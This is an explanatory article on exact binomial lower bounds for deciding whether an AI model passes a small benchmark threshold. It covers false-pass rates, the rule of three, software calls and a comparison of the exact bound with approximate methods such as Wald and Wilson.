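# Exact binomial lower bounds for deciding whether a model passes a small benchmark

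## What a pass threshold on a small benchmark asks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (the items) that evaluators use to measure what an AI model can do. Some organisations base decisions on the score. A developer might release a model only if it resolves enough of a set of support tickets, and a hospital might buy software only if its underlying model correctly answers enough questions about local prescribing rules. Such a rule is a gate, and its threshold is the success rate that the model must be shown to exceed. Good items take time to write and check, so a gate often uses only a hundred or so, and with that few, luck alone can move a score by several percentage points. The exact binomial lower bound, a standard way to allow for luck, is the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the number of correct answers.

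A model that answers 77 of 96 items correctly scores 80.2%, just enough to pass an 80% threshold, since 76 correct answers would give 79.2%. A model whose long-run accuracy on such items is exactly 80%, and so does not exceed the threshold, would get 77 or more right about 54% of the time. A model with a long-run accuracy of 79% would do so about 44% of the time, and one at 75% about one time in seven. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound for 77 of 96 is only about 72%. The score is therefore decent evidence that the model's long-run accuracy is above 72%, but very weak evidence that it is above 80%.

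### The score and the true pass rate

This matters because the people who run the gate usually want to know how the model will do on the next support ticket or prescription, not only that it got 77 of the 96 items right. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the items that could have been chosen. The same data can show a clear difference between two models in benchmark accuracy without establishing which has the higher generalized accuracy.

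The gates discussed here set a threshold, *p*₀, for the true pass rate, *p*, which is the probability that the model answers a new item of the same kind correctly. The benchmark score only estimates *p*, which can't be observed directly.

Because *p* is defined over items of the same kind as those in the benchmark, the binomial bound supports conclusions only about such items. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules with 142 questions. He describes his items as draws from the precise, checkable rules that he would write questions about, not as draws from clinical practice. A high true pass rate on such items therefore doesn't show how well a model would do in a consultation. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a coding benchmark with very stable scores, whose items came from a tutorial site that the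 best-scoring models had seen in training. More items and a tighter bound would improve the estimate of *p* on that benchmark but would not show that the models can code.

### From one item to ninety-six

We can treat each item with a right-or-wrong answer as a toss of a biased coin that lands on "correct" with probability *p*. The binomial distribution then gives the probability of each possible number of correct answers.

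Suppose *p* is 80%. The model can get exactly four of the five right in five different ways, because the one wrong answer can fall on any of the five items. Each way has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 8.2%. Five times that is about 41%. The same counting gives the rest:

| Correct answers out of 5 | Ways it can happen | Probability if *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03% |
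| 1 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 20.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 32.8% |

In general, for *n* items and *k* correct answers,

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where the first factor is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* items the model gets right, and the remaining factors are the probability of any one of those ways.

A model with a true pass rate of 80% would meet a threshold of four out of five about 74% of the time (41.0% for exactly four correct plus 32.8% for all five). If the threshold were a perfect score, the model would still pass about a third of the time, and a model with a true pass rate of 60% would pass about 8% of the time. Even a perfect score on five items cannot establish that the true pass rate is above 80%.

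The same idea applies with 96 items, but the arithmetic is longer. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% gets 76.8 items right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 items, or roughly four percentage points. About three times in four, it gets between 73 and 81 items right, so its score can range from 76% to 84% with no change in ability. The 54% in the opening case is the sum of the binomial probabilities of getting 77, 78 and so on up to 96 items right.

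### Two ways to be wrong

A false pass occurs when the gate passes a model whose true pass rate is at or below the threshold, and a false fail occurs when it does not pass a model whose true pass rate is above the threshold. The rule "pass at 77 or more" gives a false pass more than half the time for a model whose true pass rate is exactly 80%, and a false fail about 8% of the time for a model at 85%.

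Statisticians handle the first of these by starting from the unwelcome assumption and asking whether the data can overturn it. That assumption is the null hypothesis. For a gate it reads "the true pass rate is at or below the threshold", or

$$H_0: p \le p_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p > p_0.$$

With the null hypothesis set this way, the model passes only if its score is too high to attribute to luck; a lack of evidence that the model is bad is not enough. The error level, *α*, determines how high the score must be. It is the largest chance of a false pass that the rule is designed to allow, usually 5%. Statistics textbooks call a false pass a Type I error and *α* the significance level. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) defines the significance level as the maximum long-run proportion of such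 errors over repeated samples.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses a test of this form to check whether language models beat random guessing. The test computes the binomial probability that a guesser who is right with probability 1/*k* would score at least as high as the model did. The model counts as better than a guesser only if this probability is *α* or less. A gate uses the same test with its pass threshold in place of the guessing rate. For a score of 77 out of 96 and a threshold of 80%, the probability is 54%, more than ten times the limit at a 5% error level.

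The null hypothesis covers every true pass rate from zero up to 80%, but one calculation, at 80%, is enough. A model with a higher true pass rate is more likely to reach any given score, so among the models that should not pass, one at exactly 80% is the most likely to pass. If a rule limits that model's chance of passing to 5%, every weaker model's chance is below 5%.

A score that fails to reject the null hypothesis does not confirm it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large tail probability shows only that the data would be unsurprising under the hypothesis, and the same data may be just as unsurprising under many others. A model that passes 77 of 96 items may well have a true pass rate of 83%, but the score is also compatible with 76%. *α* does not limit the rate of false fails either. That rate depends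 on how far the model's true pass rate is above the threshold and on the number of items.

### What 95% confidence means

The exact one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which a score of 77 or more would have a probability of exactly 5%. It is about 72.3% here. Finding it uses the same test, but solves for the rate instead of fixing it at 80% and calculating the probability of a score this high. Software computes the bound as a quantile of a beta distribution, the form that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives for pass/fail evaluations. If the binomial model holds, a gate that passes a model only when this bound is above the threshold will pass a model whose true rate is at or below the threshold at most 5% of the time.

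The 95% describes the procedure. If evaluators computed such a bound for many models and benchmarks, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or below the corresponding true pass rates. It does not follow that there is a 95% probability that this model's true rate is above 72%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this inference the fundamental confidence fallacy and illustrate it with a deliberately trivial procedure. The procedure draws two observations from a continuous population and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. Over many repetitions it captures the true mean half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure. Yet anyone who looks at a particular interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean. A procedure's long-run success rate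 is therefore different from the probability that a particular result is correct, although the difference is harder to see with ordinary intervals.

The share of passes that are false depends on which models are tested, as well as on the error level. Reading a 5% error level as that share is a second misreading, and it does more harm at a gate than the first. Suppose 100 models are tested, 90 of them exactly at the threshold and 10 far enough above it to pass 80% of the time. A rule with a 5% false-pass rate passes, on average, 4.5 of the 90 and eight of the 10, so more than a third of the passes are false even though the rule works as designed. If all 100 models were well above the threshold, none of the passes would be false.

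Calculating the probability that *this* model is good enough requires an assumption about how likely various true pass rates were before the test. This assumption is called a prior distribution, and the result is a Bayesian interval. Greenland and colleagues note that such a calculation is possible, but the developer and the regulator may dispute the prior, which leaves open whether a gate should rest on one. One attraction of the exact bound is that it needs no prior.

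Training in statistics seems to offer little protection against these mistakes. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all false by the strict definition. About 2% marked all six as false, and the more experienced respondents did no better. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire's design, so the 2% may be too low, but surveys with other questions also found widespread error. Whoever reports a gate's result should probably expect readers to read "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that the model is fine, and word the report accordingly.

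### Why the bound has one side

Most published intervals are two-sided. The exact 95% interval for a score of 77 out of 96 is about 71% to 88%. It splits the 5% error evenly, allowing 2.5% for a true rate below the interval and 2.5% for one above it.

A pass decision requires only a lower bound on the true pass rate. If the true rate is higher than expected, the model still deserves to pass. The only error *α* has to limit is passing a model whose true rate is lower than claimed, so the whole 5% should go to the lower bound. Greenland and colleagues reject the common advice to always use two-sided tests. Their counterexample resembles a pass decision, because testing whether a new drug is *at least* as good as the standard one calls for a one-sided test.

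In the example, the choice moves the lower limit from about 71% to about 72%, and both are below the 80% threshold. The choice can change the verdict when the lower limit is closer to the threshold. An evaluator who compares the threshold with the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is testing at an error level of 2.5%, perhaps unintentionally. A stricter test is fine, but the evaluator should choose it deliberately.

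A two-sided interval does make sense when the rule can lead to either of two findings. Epstein used one, computed with an approximate formula, to test whether the leading model measurably failed or measurably cleared a set threshold. He originally planned a threshold of 90% but raised it to 95% after learning the results of an earlier release of the benchmark. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 scored items right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval contains both 90% and 95%, so the verdict was undecided under either threshold.

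Some gates require an upper bound instead of a lower one. For example, a laboratory may need to show that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than some tolerable rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the capability is present at the threshold rate or above. They report that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the negative claims that accompanied them. The mathematics is the same with the direction reversed, but the laboratory must now show that the success rate is low, so a score too low to pass an ordinary gate may support a safety claim.

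### What the binomial model assumes

The 54% and the 72% both come from the binomial model, which depends on several conditions. The evaluators fix the number of items before they start and count every one. Each item has two possible outcomes, and the answer key correctly identifies which one occurred. The items are a random draw from the population the gate is meant to cover. They may differ in difficulty, because *p* is the model's average success rate over that population. The items are independent, so for a given *p*, getting one right does not make getting another right more likely. The model and its settings stay the same throughout. Nobody picked this run, benchmark or model for the report because its score looked good. Greenland and colleagues count that last condition as part of the statistical model, as much as the formula, and stress that every test is a test of all its assumptions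 together. A score too high for an 80% model may therefore mean that the true pass rate is above 80%, or that one of these conditions failed.

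## How to compute the exact lower bound

If those conditions hold, a single equation defines the exact lower bound, and a few lines of code can solve it. The method comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934). In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits illustrated in the case of the binomial*, they printed charts for finding the limits for a proportion and planning sample sizes, which software has since replaced. In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) calls the Clopper-Pearson interval by far the most widely used exact interval and notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

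### Turning the test around

To find the lower bound, we keep the score fixed and test every possible pass rate, not only the threshold. Suppose a model gets 84 of 96 items right, a score of 87.5%. If its true pass rate were 70%, the chance of getting 84 or more right would be below one in a thousand, so we reject 70%. At 87.5%, the chance is more than half, so we do not reject that rate. The lower bound is the rate between these two at which the chance is exactly *α*. Statisticians call this inverting the test.

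For *k* correct answers out of *n*, the lower bound *p*<sub>L</sub> is the solution of

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = \alpha .$$

The sum is the upper tail of the distribution, which is the probability of getting the observed score or higher. When *k* is at least 1, the tail rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the rate does, so the equation has exactly one solution, and the test rejects every rate below it. When *k* is 0, the sum covers every possible outcome and equals 1 at any rate. A score of zero therefore can't rule out any rate as too low, so *p*<sub>L</sub> is set to 0 by convention.

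Most software avoids writing out the sum, because the bound is also a quantile of a beta distribution (a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1):

$$p_L = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\; k,\; n-k+1).$$

To see why, suppose a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each item, with all values equally likely, and marks the item correct if its number is at most *p*. Each item is then correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, as in the binomial model. At least *k* items are correct exactly when the *k*-th smallest of the *n* numbers is at most *p*. By a standard result, the *k*-th smallest number has a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1. The tail sum at *p* is therefore the probability that a variable with this distribution is at most *p*. The rate at which that probability equals *α* is, by definition, the distribution's *α*-quantile. For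 84 correct out of 96, the parameters are 84 and 13.

### 84 of 96, worked through

Start with the p-value at an 80% threshold, which is the chance that a model with a true pass rate of exactly 80% gets 84 or more right. There are about 625 trillion ways to choose which 12 of the 96 items the model gets wrong, and each has probability 0.8<sup>84</sup> × 0.2<sup>12</sup>. The product is 1.852%. The remaining terms don't need such large numbers, because each follows from the one before:

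$$P(X=i+1) = P(X=i)\times\frac{n-i}{i+1}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

To go from 84 to 85, for instance, multiply by 12/85 and then by 4, which gives 1.046%. The terms shrink quickly:

| Correct answers | Probability if *p* = 80% | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1.852% | 1.852% |
| 85 | 1.046% | 2.897% |
| 86 | 0.535% | 3.432% |
| 87 | 0.246% | 3.678% |
| 88 | 0.101% | 3.779% |
| 89 | 0.036% | 3.815% |
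| 90 to 96 | 0.015% | 3.830% |

The p-value is about 0.038. That is below 0.05, so the test rejects 80%, and the lower bound must be somewhat higher.

We find the lower bound by bisection. We start with rates of 80%, where the tail probability is below 5%, and 82%, where it is above 5%. We then compute the tail probability at the midpoint, keep the half of the interval that contains the rate where it equals 5%, and repeat.

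| Rate tried | Chance of 84 or more | The bound is between |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 9.83% | 80% and 82% |
| 81% | 6.25% | 80% and 81% |
| 80.5% | 4.91% | 80.5% and 81% |
| 80.75% | 5.55% | 80.5% and 80.75% |
| 80.625% | 5.22% | 80.5% and 80.625% |
| 80.5625% | 5.07% | 80.5% and 80.5625% |

Halving the interval a few more times gives 80.54%. So with 84 of 96 correct, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is about 80.5%, seven percentage points below the score.

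Thulin gives a formula that can serve as a check with a pocket calculator. If *p̂* is the score as a fraction and *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% error level, then for any score other than zero or a perfect one,

$$p_L \approx \hat p - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} + \frac{2\left(\tfrac12-\hat p\right)z^2-(1+\hat p)}{3n}.$$

He describes the approximation as good for about 40 or more observations. For 84 of 96 it gives 80.6%, which is close enough to the exact bound to catch a typing error. The exact figure is needed to decide whether a model passes when the threshold is within 0.1 percentage points of the bound.

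### Comparing the bound or the p-value

An evaluator can check either whether the p-value at the threshold *p*₀ is below *α* or whether the lower bound *p*<sub>L</sub> is above *p*₀. The two checks always give the same verdict, because the tail probability rises with the rate and equals *α* at *p*<sub>L</sub>. The p-value is the tail probability at *p*₀, so it is below *α* exactly when *p*₀ is below *p*<sub>L</sub>. For a score of 84 out of 96, an 80% threshold and an *α* of 5%, the lower bound is 80.5% and the p-value is 3.8%, so the model passes both checks. The earlier score of 77 fails both.

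If the p-value equals *α* exactly, the lower bound equals the threshold. This almost never happens with round thresholds, but a written rule should specify whether a tie counts as a pass.

The lower bound is usually better to publish than a p-value, because readers can compare the bound with any threshold. If the bound is 80.5%, the score passes at thresholds of 75% and 80% but not at 81%. A p-value of 0.038 for the 80% threshold applies only to that threshold, so a reader interested in another one has to calculate a new p-value.

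### Why false passes stay within the error level

If the evaluators fix *n*, *p*₀ and *α* before the test, the probability of a false pass is at most *α*.

1. As the number of correct answers goes up, the p-value at *p*₀ goes down, because the tail contains fewer outcomes. So there is a smallest number of correct answers, *c*, whose p-value is at most *α*, and the gate passes a model exactly when it gets *c* or more right. This *c* is the passing count.
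2. A model whose true pass rate is exactly *p*₀ passes with probability P(X ≥ *c* | *p*₀). That is the p-value of *c*, which is at most *α* because of how we chose *c*.
3. Now take a weaker model, with a true pass rate *p* below *p*₀, and give both models the same random number for each item. Any number that is at most *p* is also at most *p*₀, so the threshold model gets every item right that the weaker model does. Whenever the weaker model reaches *c*, the threshold model does too. The weaker model's chance of passing can't be higher, so it is also at most *α*.

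Sometimes even a perfect score does not pass, as with the earlier five-item test and an 80% threshold. The false-pass rate is then zero because no model can pass.

Giving both models the same random numbers is only a way to compare two probabilities. Real models need not get the same items right. The bound is exact because its guarantee comes from the binomial distribution, so it doesn't require a large sample or a normal approximation.

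The exact method chooses the smallest passing count *c* that keeps the false-pass rate at or below 5%. Because *c* must be a whole number, the rate is usually below 5% rather than exactly 5%. For 96 items and an 80% threshold, *c* is 84, and a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% passes 3.8% of the time. Lowering *c* to 83 would raise that to 6.8%.

### Perfect scores and the rule of three

If the model gets every item right, the tail contains a single outcome and the equation shrinks to *p*<sub>L</sub><sup>*n*</sup> = *α*. Taking the *n*-th root gives

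$$p_L = \alpha^{1/n}.$$

If a model answers all 96 of 96 items correctly, the lower bound on its accuracy at a 5% error level is 0.05<sup>1/96</sup>, or about 96.9%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true error rate of about one item in 33.

The formula also gives the smallest number of items on which a perfect score clears a threshold *p*₀. A model that answers all *n* items correctly passes if *p*₀<sup>*n*</sup> is at most *α*. With *α* = 5%, an 80% threshold requires 14 items, since 0.8<sup>14</sup> is about 4.4% and 0.8<sup>13</sup> is about 5.5%. A 90% threshold requires 29 items and a 95% threshold requires 59.

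There is a version simple enough for mental arithmetic. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is *e*<sup>−2.996/*n*</sup>. For small *x*, *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> is close to 1 − *x*, and rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives

$$p_L \approx 1 - \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 96 items this is 96.875%, against an exact 96.93%. Both simplifications push the result down, so the shortcut never overstates the bound.

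Medical researchers call this the rule of three and usually state it in terms of failures. If none of *n* patients has a complication, the complication rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and its origin is unknown. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with their paper *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommend it for more than 30 patients, though even for 20 it gives a maximum risk of 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

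Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The highest rate of such injuries compatible with the data ranged from 4 per 1,000 operations in one series to 12 per 100 in another. One of the reports called its technique "the method of choice", a kind of claim that Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible when based on a single study. A perfect score on a small benchmark should be interpreted with the same caution.

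The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit on the error rate, but people often treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such deliberately conservative bounds may backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. Suppose a company's model gets 96 of 96 support tickets right, and the company plans staffing for the next 10,000. If it uses the lower bound on accuracy, it will plan for about 307 mistakes, though the data are equally compatible with far fewer. The paper instead recommends a prior that includes all the available information, which seems right for the staffing plan. The warning matters less for the gate, which uses the bound only to decide whether the model has cleared the threshold.

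### Pseudocode and library calls

The algorithm needs one function for the tail and another for the bisection.

```
function tail(k, n, p):                  # chance of k or more correct
    total = 0
    for i from k to n:
        total = total + choose(n, i) * p^i * (1 - p)^(n - i)
    return total

function lower_bound(k, n, alpha):       # alpha below 0.5
    if k == 0:
        return 0
    low  = 0
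    high = k / n
    repeat 50 times:
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if tail(k, n, mid) < alpha:
            low = mid                    # the test rejects this rate
        else:
            high = mid
    return low
```

The search can use the score as its upper end, because a model whose true pass rate equals its score has at least an even chance of doing that well again. Returning `low` rather than `high` is cautious because any leftover rounding error then makes the bound too low rather than too high. With more than about a thousand items, `choose(n, i)` can become too large for floating-point numbers, so a library function is safer.

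In Python, the SciPy library does both calculations:

```
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

result = binomtest(84, n=96, p=0.80, alternative='greater')
result.pvalue                                     # about 0.0383
result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95).low   # about 0.8054

beta.ppf(0.05, 84, 96 - 84 + 1)                   # about 0.8054
```

An example in the documentation for SciPy's *binomtest* shows that `alternative='greater'` gives a lower bound. Three of 15 cars are unsafe, and the 95% interval runs from 0.0568 to 1.0. Substituting 0.0568 into the tail sum for three or more out of 15 gives 5%. The documentation for *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* lists the Clopper–Pearson method as the default and cites the 1934 paper. SciPy's source code solves the tail equation with a numerical root-finder and returns zero when *k* is zero, as in the pseudocode.

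The equivalent calls in the statistics language R are `binom.test(84, 96, p = 0.80, alternative = "greater")` and `qbeta(0.05, 84, 13)`. The R Project's *Exact Binomial Test* explains that the two-sided test computes its default p-value and its Clopper–Pearson interval by different methods, so the two can disagree about a threshold near the edge of the interval. The one-sided call doesn't have this problem, and the developers intend to change the two-sided default so that the p-value and interval match.

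### Slips that change the result

Each of the calculations in this table produces a number without any error message, and only the first is the exact one-sided 95% bound.

| Calculation for 84 of 96 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% quantile of Beta(84, 13) | 80.5% |
| 2.5% quantile of Beta(84, 13), the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval | 79.2% |
| 5% quantile of Beta(84, 12), without the "+ 1" | 81.6% |
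| 5% quantile of Beta(13, 84), with the parameters swapped | 8.2% |

The easiest mistake is to use the two-sided interval, because it is the default in SciPy and R. Here it turns a pass at 80% into a fail. For a perfect 96 of 96, it lowers the bound from 96.9% to 96.2%, even though a perfect score leaves no room for error on the upper side. According to its documentation, the Clopper–Pearson interval in statsmodels, another Python package, also puts *α*/2 in each tail and makes no adjustment at the extremes. If the software offers only two-sided intervals, an evaluator can compute a 90% interval and use its lower end, which is the one-sided 95% bound.

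Swapping the beta parameters gives an absurdly low bound for a high score, so somebody will probably notice. The error is harder to spot when the score is near 50%. For 50 of 96, the swap lowers the bound by only about three percentage points, from 43% to 40%.

Leaving out the "+ 1" is more dangerous, because the result looks plausible and errs towards passing. At an 80% threshold, it would pass a model with 83 correct answers. A similar mistake in computing the p-value would also pass this model. Many libraries have a function for the probability of *more than* *k* successes, but the test needs the probability of *k or more*, so the call must use *k* − 1. For a score of 83, entering 83 instead of 82 gives 3.8%, when the correct p-value is 6.8%.

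The names of the options can mislead as well. In SciPy, `'greater'` produces a lower bound. In Perktold's *Source code for statsmodels.stats.proportion* (2013), `'larger'` sets the lower limit to zero and returns an upper bound, and the option for a lower bound is `'smaller'`. The default method there is a normal approximation, so the call also needs `method='beta'`:

```
proportion_confint(84, 96, alpha=0.05, method='beta', alternative='smaller')
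```

Some versions of statsmodels have no `alternative` argument. In those, setting `alpha=0.10` and reading the lower limit gives the same 80.5%. A perfect score is a good first test of the code in any library, because the right answer is known in advance. For 96 of 96, the code should return 0.9693.

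## Which scores pass on 96 items, under exact and approximate bounds

Once evaluators fix the number of items and the error level, they can calculate the minimum number of correct answers needed to pass at each threshold before testing the model. The table below gives these counts under the exact rule for 96 items and a 5% error level. The false-pass rates are for a model whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold, and the last column shows what the rate would be if the passing count were one lower.

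| Threshold | Passing count | Score at that count | False-pass rate | False-pass rate with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 87.5% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| 85% | 88 | 91.7% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 92 | 95.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 95% | 95 | 99.0% | 4.4% | 13.6% |
| 97% | none | – | 0% | 5.4% (for 96 correct) |

A model must score well above a threshold to clear it. Clearing 80% takes a score of 87.5%, clearing 90% allows at most four wrong answers, and clearing 95% allows at most one. No score clears 97%, because a model whose true pass rate is exactly 97% gets all 96 items right 5.4% of the time, which is slightly above the 5% limit.

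### Why the false-pass rate is below 5%

Because scores are whole numbers of items, the false-pass rate changes in jumps. At an 80% threshold, for example, lowering the passing score by one item raises the rate from 3.8% to 6.8%. The jumps are larger at high thresholds. A model with a true pass rate of 95% gets exactly 94 items right about 9% of the time, so lowering the passing score from 95 to 94 raises the rate from 4.4% to 13.6%.

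A rule could reach exactly 5% by randomising some verdicts. At the 80% threshold, the gate would pass every model with 84 or more correct answers and a random 39% of the models with 83. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that no method can always achieve the stated confidence level without such randomisation. But randomisation could give two models with identical answers different verdicts, which would be hard to defend to the developer whose model failed.

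Because of these jumps, adding a few items can make a gate stricter. With a 90% threshold, a benchmark of 96 to 102 items allows four wrong answers, and the false-pass rate falls from 3.1% at 96 items to 2.1% at 102. At 103 items the rule allows a fifth wrong answer, and the rate jumps to 4.8%. It is therefore worth computing the passing count for a few neighbouring sizes before choosing one.

### The ceiling for a perfect score

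A perfect score on 96 items gives a lower bound of 96.9%, so a benchmark of this size cannot show that a model meets a higher threshold. The next table extends the earlier minimum sizes for a perfect score to thresholds of 97% and 99%, and adds the smallest benchmark on which a model can make one mistake and still pass.

| Threshold | Items needed with no mistakes | Items needed with one mistake |
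|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 97% | 99 | 157 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

An organisation that wants to show 99% accuracy with a hundred items has therefore set a test that no model can pass.

With a 95% threshold, the minimum benchmark size is 59 items, and a model must answer all of them correctly to pass. A single ambiguous question or typing error in the answer key can therefore fail a model that makes no real mistakes. Allowing one wrong answer at the same threshold takes 93 items, so a model can miss one item on the 96-item benchmark and still pass.

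### Two approximate bounds

Many evaluation reports replace the binomial distribution with a normal curve. The simplest version, known as the Wald bound, subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the score:

$$p_L = \hat p - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* and *z* (1.645) are the same as in Thulin's formula. For a score of 83 out of 96 (86.5%), the formula subtracts 5.7 percentage points, giving a lower bound of 80.7%. The model therefore passes an 80% gate under this formula, although its exact bound is 79.3%.

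Edwin Wilson proposed a better approximation in 1927. Wilson's method also uses a normal curve, but it takes the spread of the curve from the pass rate under test instead of from the observed score. Solving for the rate at which the test just stops rejecting gives

$$p_L = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The formula looks worse than the rule behind it. A score of *k* passes at threshold *p*₀ if

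$$k > np_0 + z\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}.$$

For an 80% threshold, the right-hand side is 76.8 + 1.645 × 3.92, or about 83.2, so the passing count is 84, the same as under the exact bound.

The three methods give these lower bounds for high scores on 96 items:

| Correct answers | Score | Exact bound | Wilson bound | Wald bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 86.5% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| 84 | 87.5% | 80.5% | 80.9% | 81.9% |
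| 85 | 88.5% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| 86 | 89.6% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| 87 | 90.6% | 84.2% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| 88 | 91.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| 89 | 92.7% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 88.3% |
| 90 | 93.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| 91 | 94.8% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 92 | 95.8% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| 93 | 96.9% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| 94 | 97.9% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| 95 | 99.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
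| 96 | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 100.0% |

The Wald bound is more than a percentage point too high throughout, and the error grows as scores approach the maximum. Under this bound, the lowest passing scores are 83 at a threshold of 80%, 91 at 90%, 94 at 95% and 95 at 97%. The corresponding false-pass rates are 6.8%, 7.3%, 13.6% and 21%, the last being about four times the nominal 5%.

The error comes from estimating the spread from the score itself. A lucky high score makes the estimated spread too small, and the luckier the score, the larger the error. Suppose a model's true pass rate is exactly at the 97% threshold, so that its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 1.7 items. If it gets 95 of the 96 items right, the formula estimates the standard deviation at only 1.0. This puts the score 1.9 standard deviations above the threshold, when it is really 1.1 above.

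With a perfect score, the estimated spread is zero, so the approximate lower bound is 100%. The model then passes at any threshold below 100%, including 99.9%. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 99.9% gets all 96 items right about 91% of the time.

Textbooks usually advise using the normal approximation only when the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5 (or 10). A model whose true accuracy equals a 90% threshold is expected to get 9.6 of the 96 items wrong, which meets the minimum of 5, yet its false-pass rate is 7.3%. Brown and his co-authors found such advice defective in a sample of 11 popular texts. They also showed that a larger sample does not reliably improve the interval's coverage. When the true rate is 0.5%, the two-sided 95% Wald interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% with 592.

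Wilson's bound is much closer to the exact one. It requires the same counts at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, but at 97% it passes a perfect score, which the exact rule fails. Its false-pass rate there is 5.4%. The agreement at the round thresholds is partly luck. Wilson's bound is 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points above the exact one in every row of the table, and the two methods disagree whenever the threshold lies between the two bounds for the same score. Among the 18 whole-number thresholds from 80% to 97%, they disagree at 82%, 83%, 87%, 91% and 97%, where Wilson's false-pass rates range from 5.1% to 6.0%. At a threshold just below 97.3%, the rate would be 6.9%.

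### Mid-P and Jeffreys bounds

The exact rule is stricter than intended because scores can only be whole numbers of items. Two other methods are meant to correct this. The mid-P method counts only half the probability of the observed score. For 83 correct and a threshold of 80%, it adds the 3.8% chance of getting 84 or more to half of the 3.0% chance of getting exactly 83. The total is 5.3%, just above the 5% limit, so 83 still fails.

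Halving the probability of the observed score matters most when the score is perfect, because there are no higher scores whose probabilities would be added. The mid-P bound is then (2*α*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or 97.6% for 96 items. A model with that true pass rate would get a perfect score about 10% of the time, twice the stated error level.

The Jeffreys bound is Bayesian. Its prior distribution gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, and the lower bound is the *α*-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½. Brown and colleagues observe that the exact formula would give the same bound if the model had half a correct answer more. With a 90% threshold, that half answer is enough for the Jeffreys bound to pass a model with 91 correct answers, which the exact bound fails. The Jeffreys bound's false-pass rate is then 7.3%.

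With a perfect score, the Jeffreys bound is about 98.0%. But a model whose true pass rate is 98% would get all 96 items right 14% of the time, which is too often for a 95% bound. Brown and his co-authors noticed this problem near 0% and 100%, and their modified Jeffreys interval uses the exact lower limit for a perfect score. With this change, 96 out of 96 no longer passes a 97% threshold.

They also argued that the Jeffreys interval is approximately the mid-P interval. Thulin found that in this argument they had mistakenly treated the inverse of a sum of two functions as the sum of their inverses. The two methods tend to give similar answers, but they differ for a score of 91 out of 96 at a 90% threshold. The mid-P value is 5.2%, which fails, and the corresponding Jeffreys probability is 4.9%, which passes.

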